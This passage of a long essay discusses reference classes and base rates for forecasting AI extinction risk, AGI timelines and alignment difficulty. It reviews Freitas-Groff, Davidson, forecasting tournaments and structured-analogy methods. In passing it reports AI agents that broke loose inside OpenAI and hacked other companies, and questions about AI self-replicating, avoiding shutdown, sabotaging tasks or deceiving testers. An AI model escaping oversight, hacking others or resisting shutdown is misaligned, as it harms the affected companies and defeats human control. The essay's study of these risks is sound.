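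Freitas-Groff weighted the estimates within a class equally by default, but he gave near duplicates less weight and occasionally adjusted other weights on intuition. Across classes, he gave the most weight to species, then to known threats, and far less to the rest. Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The weighted average was about 0.03% or 4%, depending on the kind of average. For control, the range was 5% to 60% and the averages were 16% and 26%.

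Freitas-Groff described the work as rough and admitted to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the model. For example, the mean for the species class is 6.7% in his summary but 8.2% in the detailed section. The gap between his estimates for extinction and control doesn't depend on such details. Almost any count will make control look likelier, because inventions and organisations have taken over large parts of life many times, and nothing has ever killed everyone. But an AI could deprive people of any say in their future without killing them. He didn't count that as extinction, or necessarily as a bad kind of control, so neither of his ranges measures it.

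### His answer to the charge of tennis

Freitas-Groff expected critics to call this reference-class tennis, a charge he considered informative but "not all that damning". He argued that some classes are more plausible than others, even when there are many, and that the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. He agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody should use a reference class to end a discussion, and offered his own as a starting point.

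His estimates are most useful for showing what someone has to argue to defend a given level of risk. Only the estimate based on the fate of the large animals puts the odds of extinction above one half, so a pessimist who puts the risk at 90% can't appeal to history in general. The pessimist has to argue that humans, and not other apes, are the right comparison, or else argue from how AI works. An optimist who puts the risk at one in a million has to explain why the species class deserves almost no weight. Neither has to accept the other's reference class.

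The range is less informative than it looks. It covers only the figures that one researcher obtained from the classes he thought of, and another researcher's classes could widen it. The range is enough to show that history doesn't justify ignoring the risk or treating it as certain, but its upper end is about 1,700 times its lower end, and a government would make quite different decisions at the two ends.

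### An estimate from no extinctions

The class of past inventions shows how much can depend on the definition of a case. No invention has ever killed everyone, so the observed rate is zero. A rate of zero would mean that no invention ever could, which is too much to conclude from a limited record. Freitas-Groff therefore began with a standard assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. It works like Laplace's rule of succession, except that it adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the count, where Laplace adds one of each. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is:

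estimate = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

To find *n*, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story of a catastrophe close to extinction. He counted them as single inventions and again as distinct categories. For a third count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and applied that share to the past. The formula, run backwards from his fifty-year estimates, gives the number of cases in each count:

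| What he counted | Number of cases | Estimated chance of extinction | Rate that would leave only a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Single threatening inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Single inventions, inferred from today's technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The estimates in the first two rows differ by a factor of eight, mostly because one counts inventions and the other counts categories. An average category contains nine inventions, and the same method gives about a 5% chance that at least one of the next nine inventions causes extinction, nearly the same as for one more category. A forecaster who uses these figures has to decide whether superintelligence is one more invention, comparable to a single type of bomb, or a whole category in which many companies will build many systems. The second seems closer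 to how companies develop AI, and it favours the 5% figure.

The third row conflicts with the second, even though both count single inventions. The third row's count is about 7 and the second's is 81, because the two methods set different standards for what would have looked threatening at the time. Nobody systematically recorded what people feared, so later researchers have to imagine it, already knowing that none of the inventions killed everyone.

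The estimates also depend on the prior. Laplace's rule would give 9.1% for nine categories and 1.2% for 81 inventions, roughly double the figures above. No invention has caused extinction, so the numerator of the formula comes entirely from the prior. Both rules put the chance of extinction at 50% before any inventions are counted, which is why Freitas-Groff thinks the results are probably too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

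Counts from the historical record also suffer from survivorship bias, which no choice of prior can fix. People can make these counts only if humanity has survived, so the counts will never include a human extinction, however dangerous the inventions were. This filters the record much as an advocate does by choosing success stories. Freitas-Groff raises this difficulty for natural threats such as asteroids, and philosophers disagree about how large a correction it requires. The species reference class largely avoids the problem because people can count the extinctions of other animals.

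### Counting the work

Freitas-Groff counted outcomes. Another way to use the record is to count the effort that past problems took. The 2026 essay on how hard alignment is did this for three marks on Chris Olah's scale and for alignment itself. The unit is the person-year, one person working full-time for a year:

| Project | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
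| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P vs NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

Language models made these estimates. For steam safety, Apollo and P vs NP, the author asked Claude to research rough figures. For alignment, the author asked both Claude and ChatGPT several times, starting from a published headcount of safety researchers. In the versions that drew on further research, Claude's highest estimate was about 12,000 and ChatGPT's was 26,000. The author couldn't find out why they differed, so combined the lowest and highest figures into one wide range.

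The largest item in the steam figure is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, and the essay notes that 500 to 1,500 inspectors worked over 45 years. Multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, the upper end of which is more than double the essay's total for all steam safety work. The smaller figure could be right if most inspectors started late in the period or worked part-time, but the essay doesn't explain the difference.

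Even exact figures would not show how hard alignment is, because they cover only the work already done. The essay therefore compares alignment with how far the other fields had come after the same amount of work. Steam safety reached 10,000 person-years, a middle figure for alignment, in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached that point around 1950, when engineers in New Mexico were still test-firing captured German missiles. The author judged alignment to be less advanced than steam safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry, and estimated that it was 10% to 20% done.

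The answer depends on that guess. If 10,000 person-years have completed 10% to 20% of the work, and the rest goes at the same rate, the whole task needs 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is more than steam safety and far less than Apollo. The total would be 20,000 if the work is half done, making alignment a steam engine problem, and over 3 million if only 0.3% is done, making it an Apollo problem. Someone who thinks current methods will stop working on a superintelligence would say the share completed is close to zero, however many people have worked on those methods. Counting person-years can't settle that disagreement, because people have to take a side in it before they can estimate the share.

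One reader objected that a researcher today gets more done in a year than an engineer in 1850 did, because of better tools and faster communication. The author replied that most of the progress behind the 10% figure was recent and so already reflected this. This is reasonable for the past, but future work may differ again. The essay suggests that AI systems might do the equivalent of millions of person-years of alignment research in a few years. If they did, even a problem as big as Apollo would no longer need such a large workforce, though people would still have to check the results.

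These figures are not base rates either, since the essay looked at only three past problems, which Olah had picked as landmarks. A base rate for effort would need a list of hard problems, including abandoned ones, compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

### Counting years of failure

How much time remains for alignment depends on when AGI arrives, a question with a longer history of base-rate estimates. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what probability this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

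Laplace's rule offers a quick answer. If each year is a trial, researchers had failed 64 times by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66 and the chance within sixteen years was 20%. Davidson rejected this, because the rule starts from a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in the very first year. He wanted a more sensible starting figure and looked for it in four reference classes:

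| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies with a very large impact that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
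| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. He also made a more cautious estimate because the list leaves out failures. The second class is a check on the others. Scientists were pursuing perhaps ten such technologies in 2020, so if each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect an implausible number to succeed every decade. The third class assumes that only two developments in history have transformed society as much as people expect AGI to.

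Davidson settled on about 1 in 300. In his model, if the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, then after 64 years of failure:

chance of 16 more years without AGI = (N + 63) ÷ (N + 79)

With Laplace's starting point, *N* is 2 and the chance of no AGI is 65 ÷ 81, or 80%, which leaves the 20% chance of AGI. With *N* at 300, the chance of no AGI is 363 ÷ 379, or about 96%, which leaves 4%. Starting at 1 in 50 would give a 12% chance of AGI, and starting at 1 in 3,000 would give 0.5%. The 64 years of failure matter much less than the starting figure, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from the first few decades.

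Davidson's central estimate also depended on the unit he used to define a trial. It rose to 8% when he used growth in the total amount of research instead of calendar time, and to 15% when he used growth in computing power, which was growing so fast that many more trials would occur before 2036. Weighing these versions together, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A critic in the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, called the model useless because no clear "first trial" ever took place. The reply was that Davidson had also tried versions without independent trials, and that the result depends mostly on the starting figure and the classes behind it. That defends the mathematics but makes the forecast depend on its weakest part. Davidson described all four arguments as fairly weak and thought that others could reasonably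 differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also deliberately left out everything known about what AI systems can do. A forecaster in late 2026 has a great deal of such evidence and little reason to stay near 8%.

### How long conjectures stay open

Of the four reference classes, Davidson thought mathematical conjectures had the best data but were the least informative. Freitas-Groff had the same problem with car recalls. People keep good records of things that happen often, but few of those things resemble superintelligence.

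The data come from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its researchers listed conjectures they found on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when mathematicians had posed and resolved them, and checked the list again in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* explains that they used a standard method from medical statistics that includes unfinished cases. A conjecture from 1950 that was still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least 70 years. The results fit a curve on which half of all conjectures are resolved within 117 years, or about 0.6% of the open ones each year. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one.

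The argument about P vs NP lacked such a count. On the curve, about 72% of notable conjectures are still open after 55 years. P vs NP has been open that long, which is normal for a famous conjecture and doesn't show that it is unusually hard. A pessimist who compares alignment to P vs NP would do better to cite the curve, which also predicts that most such problems will stay open for decades.

Bergal lists several biases. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, which would make solutions look more common than they are. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make conjectures seem to take longer to solve than they do. Data on very old conjectures are sparse, and the method assumes that mathematicians' working conditions stay roughly the same.

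### When a base rate expires

In 2026 those conditions changed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both problems were among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and six of those were still open at the start of 2026. At the old rate, the chance that at least two of the six would be solved in a single year was about 1 in 2,000. This pace is more surprising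 than the proof of one old conjecture, since on the AI Impacts curve about 63% are solved within 167 years. The old rate described mathematicians working without such AI systems, so it no longer applied once mathematicians used them.

How quickly the other counts in this debate go out of date depends on what they count. Developments in AI research cannot affect a count based on what people did to Australia's large animals. The person-year figures may quickly become obsolete if AI takes over much of the research. Freitas-Groff's class of existing AI systems uses incidents from before 2024, so it leaves out the AI agents that later broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies.

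The faster pace in mathematics may not carry over to alignment. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so mathematicians could accept a proof of 17 million lines within a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these checks do not explain the proof. Mathematicians could still settle the Riemann hypothesis because they only needed to be certain that the proof was correct, not to understand it. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a superintelligence will do what its developers intend. AI may therefore speed up the parts of alignment research whose results people can test, and leave the rest about as slow as before.

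Anyone can say that an inconvenient base rate no longer applies, just as managers of late projects say that their project is different. The claim is stronger when the person can name what changed in the process and point to outcomes that the old rate makes very unlikely, as is now possible for conjectures. But the forecaster then has a long record of the old process and a short record of the new one. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. To calculate a new base rate from these results, a forecaster would also need to know how many problems the company's models had tried and failed to solve.

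## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show

Forecasting tournaments can help show whether people who reason from precedents forecast well, which arguing about the precedents doesn't reveal. Participants commit to probabilities in advance, and the organisers score them later. Participants also write down their reasons, which gives some evidence on whether people disagree about AI because they start from different precedents.

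### A gap of eight to one

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Participants made their own forecasts, revised them while working in teams, and could earn money for persuasive reasoning. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

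| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Some teams argued from past cases, noting that AI enthusiasts had wrongly predicted breakthroughs before and that events which kill even a tenth of humanity are very rare. Others argued from the details of what human extinction would require. Two million people live in the Sahara, for instance, and one team thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. Teams that expected more danger replied that AI had been advancing faster than predicted and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

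The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, and that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The choice of a precedent for AI can't easily explain this pattern, because a precedent such as the extinction of the mammoths is no reason to expect a nuclear war. A general belief about how fragile the world is could explain it better.

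The size of the gap also depends on who took part. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophes.

The forecasts may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks, but the tournament didn't test this. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's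 complaint that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly describes them as best guesses that experts make because there is little evidence. The comparison between the tournament's two groups is more reliable than either group's figure, since both answered the same question in the same format.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their group. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so this advantage is weak evidence that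 they can predict what AI will do.

### Eight weeks of argument

One explanation for the gap was that the two sides had not talked enough. To test this, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds, in April and May 2023. For the study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven participants, whom they call "concerned", were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

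The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They tried to summarise each other's views, then looked for questions that might settle the dispute.

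The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public had responded seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one cited a precedent, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

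Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said he saw no evidence that a thousand hours of discussion would have produced agreement. But nobody has tried that, and eight weeks is a short time for people to give up a worldview.

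### A slow world or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity would be very surprising. The concerned participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone after people had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

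According to one concerned participant, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for people to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for people to survive. Suppose each list has four items and everyone gives each item a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The sceptics' method then gives an extinction risk of about 6%, and the other method gives about 94%. People who are equally unsure about every step can therefore reach very different estimates because they treat different outcomes as normal.

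The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years fit this account. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause at least one severe outcome, which could be extinction, the loss of half the population or a very large drop in well-being:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

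These are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly. The groups nearly agreed about the total danger but expected it in different centuries. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

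Rosenberg and colleagues drew their account from what participants wrote and said, and did not test whether assigning precedents at random would change forecasts. The sceptics' forecasts fit a belief that the world changes slowly, but they also fit other reasons to expect delay. Some sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software and that businesses would take a long time to adopt AI. Several concerned participants said that base rates were of little help with something as new as AI, and argued from how AI systems work. The species precedent may have summed up their view without causing it.

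The search for evidence that might bring the groups together had little success. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was to ask whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer would close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, partly because the sceptics were almost sure the answer would be no, and a no would hardly change their estimates.

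In 2026, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. This makes the 1% forecast of a positive finding look too low, though an escape is not the formal finding that the question requires. According to Karger, a positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to about 1%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

Each side also gave more weight to changes of mind among people it already trusted. One concerned participant would have halved their 30% estimate if at least three of five named alignment researchers became much less worried, while the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate.

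### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
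| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four outcomes favours the experts' expectations by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1. That range is also a safer measure of what the four show together than the product of the ratios, about 65 to 1, which would be right only if the outcomes were independent. They are far from independent, since language models that improve quickly will do better on all four.

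Expecting slow change worked better for climate technology, where both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

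Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

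Earlier research on political forecasts had similar results. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), the specialists in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert judgement had trouble beating base rates when predicting changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators one to five years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite later work in which experts beat base rates on some questions over 25 years, though these forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less.

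Neither starting point, therefore, did consistently better. Assuming that the world changes slowly worked fairly well for predicting carbon capture but poorly for language models. The analogy to the arrival of a new species didn't yield a prediction for any of the 38 questions, because past extinctions, such as that of the mammoths, provide no basis for calculating a benchmark score. The trend rule did well without any distant precedent, but it only had to predict about three years ahead. Its success over that period is compatible with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that trends break when their causes change.

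### Good at benchmarks, untested on alignment

The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their beliefs about risk by 2100. These results therefore don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports similar results from a later survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them gave a more than 10% chance that machines able to do every job better than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. They predicted several benchmark scores well. For example, their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true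 figure, and they overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

These forecasters' success shows that people who worry about catastrophe can make sensible forecasts of AI progress. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. But their forecasts covered only about a year, so their success doesn't show that they were better than the 2022 participants.

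None of the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament depended on whether a model would pursue the goals its developers intended. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and someone who expects it to be hard could both have predicted that AI would reach olympiad gold in 2025. The result therefore barely favors either view, however badly the superforecasters misjudged the date. It matters for alignment mainly because faster progress leaves less time for alignment work.

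Hadshar's figures give a rough idea of how much expectations about the speed of AI progress affect the forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of about nine to a factor of six. Even superforecasters who fully corrected their views on the speed of AI would therefore probably remain much less worried than the experts.

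Questions about alignment itself would be a better test. In 2022 the organisers could have asked how often leading models would sabotage a task in a standard test three years later, or whether a company would withdraw a model because it had deceived its testers. These questions would still be about systems whose behaviour people can check, but the answers would at least distinguish forecasters who expect training to produce the intended goals from those who don't.

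### Software or a species

Surveys can reach more experts than tournaments, but they provide less information about each one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field describes the first group as comparing AI to software and the second as comparing it to a species.

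That description closely matches the split in the adversarial collaboration, but it is Field's interpretation. None of the nine statements that participants rated mentioned software or species. The survey shows that certain beliefs go together, and a precedent may be a cause of those beliefs or just a convenient label for them.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more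 likely to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their views, which is evidence against Field's explanation.

The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, including a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dwells on the dangers of other technologies. None of the passages clearly changed people's opinions. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether reading about other technologies changes experts' minds about AI. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most willing to do so.

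In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests had already said on a popular technology podcast instead of recruiting participants. They used language models to split each argument into premises and classify these as facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and rarely over current facts.

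Two of the guests argued from precedents. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the risk negligible, said that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. Koçak and colleagues found that the two disagreed about, among other things, how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The history LeCun cited includes only failures that people recovered from, while Yampolskiy assumed in his comparison that a single failure would be final. Both arguments therefore depend on prior assumptions about recovery, so swapping precedents would not have settled that question. The guests may also have given different reasons on the podcast from the ones that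 first convinced them.

### The panel in 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a standing panel that it says has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In one question, the institute asks panellists almost directly which precedent AI will resemble. They rate its likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

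The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The two groups' probabilities are now almost identical. Experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to one like the rise of humans, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

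The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported a model that achieved that success rate on tasks that take just over three hours.

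The superforecasters have moved most of the way to the experts' position on capabilities. They moved as AI improved, after months of argument had failed to persuade the sceptics of 2023. The panel's answers don't show whether the two groups have also converged on the risk of extinction. AI could matter as much as the rise of humans without causing human extinction, and 70% of the superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts.

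The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Half of the respondents in Epoch AI's analysis expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by that year.

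## Methods for weighting several imperfect precedents

Someone who thinks AI is partly like aviation and partly like computer security can use both precedents by giving each a similarity weight and combining their outcomes. The weight is a number for how much a precedent should count, based on how closely it resembles AI. Researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly on everyday problems such as strikes, takeovers and film revenues.

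### Structured analogies

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, its officials relied on the record of Milford Haven, a British oil port. They considered it the most comparable site and looked no further. But Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough for its record to prove much, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, cite this decision as an example of how people stop searching once they have a precedent that supports their forecast. They proposed a more disciplined procedure, which Green and Armstrong published in its final form in 2007:

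1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes. Unbiased experts, or experts with opposing biases, advise on the wording.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many precedents as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each precedent's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches how the precedent ended.
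5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the precedent that the expert had rated most similar.

One expert had to predict how a telecommunications company's hostile bid for another firm would end. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a forced merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The outcome of the bank takeover, the highest-rated precedent, matched a bid that succeeds at about the price offered, so that was the forecast under the rule.

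Green and Armstrong tried the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of which they disguised. The table gives the share of correct forecasts:

| What experts had to predict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the hostile bid would end | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| How artists' occupation of a gallery would end | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Whether sports players would strike, and for how long | 25% | 18% | 57% |
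| How mediation over an employee's downgraded job would end | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| How many new plants a manufacturer would build | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Whether a supermarket chain would accept a new way of selling appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Whether a country would release water to a neighbour that threatened its dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| How nurses' pay talks would end | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

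Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. They also counted experts as unaided if they were asked for precedents but couldn't think of any. Those experts did slightly better than the other unaided ones, so counting them this way did not exaggerate the method's advantage. Still, experts who can recall a similar dispute may forecast better simply because they know more about disputes.

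Part of the gain came from using a rule, instead of the experts' judgment, to turn the precedents into a forecast. After filling in the form, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own precedents, the forecast was right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Kahneman's textbook team made the same mistake when it ignored Fox's figures.

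Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. First-hand knowledge of the precedent helped more. Forecasts were right 49% of the time if the precedent came from the expert's own life or that of someone close, and 37% if it came from other people's accounts. Experts who thought of two or more precedents were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. Experts who had two or more precedents and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but that figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

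### Films, investments and a space mission

Film revenue suits this kind of forecasting better than conflicts do, because there are many past films and each has a known revenue. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested a method they call similarity-based forecasting, which Dan Lovallo describes in the McKinsey podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers collected 40 films that resembled a new one in genre, actors and story. People who had seen only the new film's poster and a line or two of description rated how similar it was to each of the 40. The researchers added these ratings to a regression, a statistical formula that predicts revenue from factors such as budget. The resulting forecasts were off by 25% on average and were more accurate than those from regression alone.

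Lovallo took the results to the head of a film studio, who said the studio's forecasts were off by 100% and that it had never used more than two comparable films. Lovallo offered to forecast the studio's next films and charge nothing unless the forecasts helped. The studio head declined, explaining that he would be in the job for only a few years and didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

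The 2012 paper also tested investment decisions in private equity, the business of buying companies to sell them later at a profit. Using a reference class led to better decisions than using a few analogies the investor already knew. McKinsey describes a similar exercise in which a private-equity group worked step by step to a forecast return of about 50%, more than double what the most similar past investments had earned.

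A reference class can be small if its members are similar enough to the case being judged. In *Optimal equity valuation using multiples*, Cooper and Lambertides (2022) found that, on average, ten closely comparable firms were as good a guide to a firm's value as all the firms in its industry.

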